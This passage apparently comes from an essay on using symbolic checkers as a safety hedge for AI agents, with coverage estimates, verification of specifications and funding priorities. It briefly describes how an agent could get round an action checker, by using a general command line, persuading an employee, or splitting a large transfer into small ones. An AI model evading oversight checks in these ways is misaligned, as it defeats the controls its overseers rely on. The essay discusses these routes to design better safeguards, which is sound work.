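The most capable hybrids are frontier language models connected to symbolic tools. Marra and colleagues say that symbolic methods are already central to such models, both as tools they call and as a source of training signals. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus says that the major AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in Claude Code. These systems are capable enough for people to use, but they are a weaker safety hedge because their neural part is the same kind of model whose failures the hedge is meant to protect against.

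### What a partial hedge could buy

A checker can be useful even if it covers only some actions. Companies could reserve strict rules for irreversible actions, such as sending money abroad or deleting the last backup. Marra and colleagues consider shields particularly important where trial and error has physical or social consequences. Suppose such actions account for 80% of the harm an agent might do. If rules cover 90% of that harm and the checker catches 99% of the covered cases, it prevents about 71% of all the harm. The agent could still read, draft and plan freely, so this approach would block fewer ordinary tasks than a gate that refuses every change.

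This works best when the dangerous action is a separate tool call with facts the checker can look up. It works badly when an agent can cause the same effect through a general command line or by persuading an employee to do it. An agent could also split one large transfer into many small ones, so the rules would have to cover sequences of actions as well as single calls.

Formal checks also become more useful as AI produces more work than people can read. Sion and April point out that line-by-line review cannot keep up with coding agents and suggest that people inspect evidence about the code instead. Marcus, in *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, says that software verification matters more than ever. Software suits this kind of check because engineers can state many of its requirements exactly, but they still have to state the right ones. In an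 example from *claimcheck*, the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

A funder also has to consider what companies would build without its money. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to connect their models to proof checkers and code interpreters, which make the models more capable. ARIA canceled its machine-learning award partly because it expected companies to do most of the work anyway. Companies have less reason to pay for outside audits of their specifications, or for translation methods whose errors are independent of their own models. They also gain little from measuring how much possible harm their rules don't cover. A safety funder could probably achieve more by paying for this work than by financing another general-purpose hybrid.
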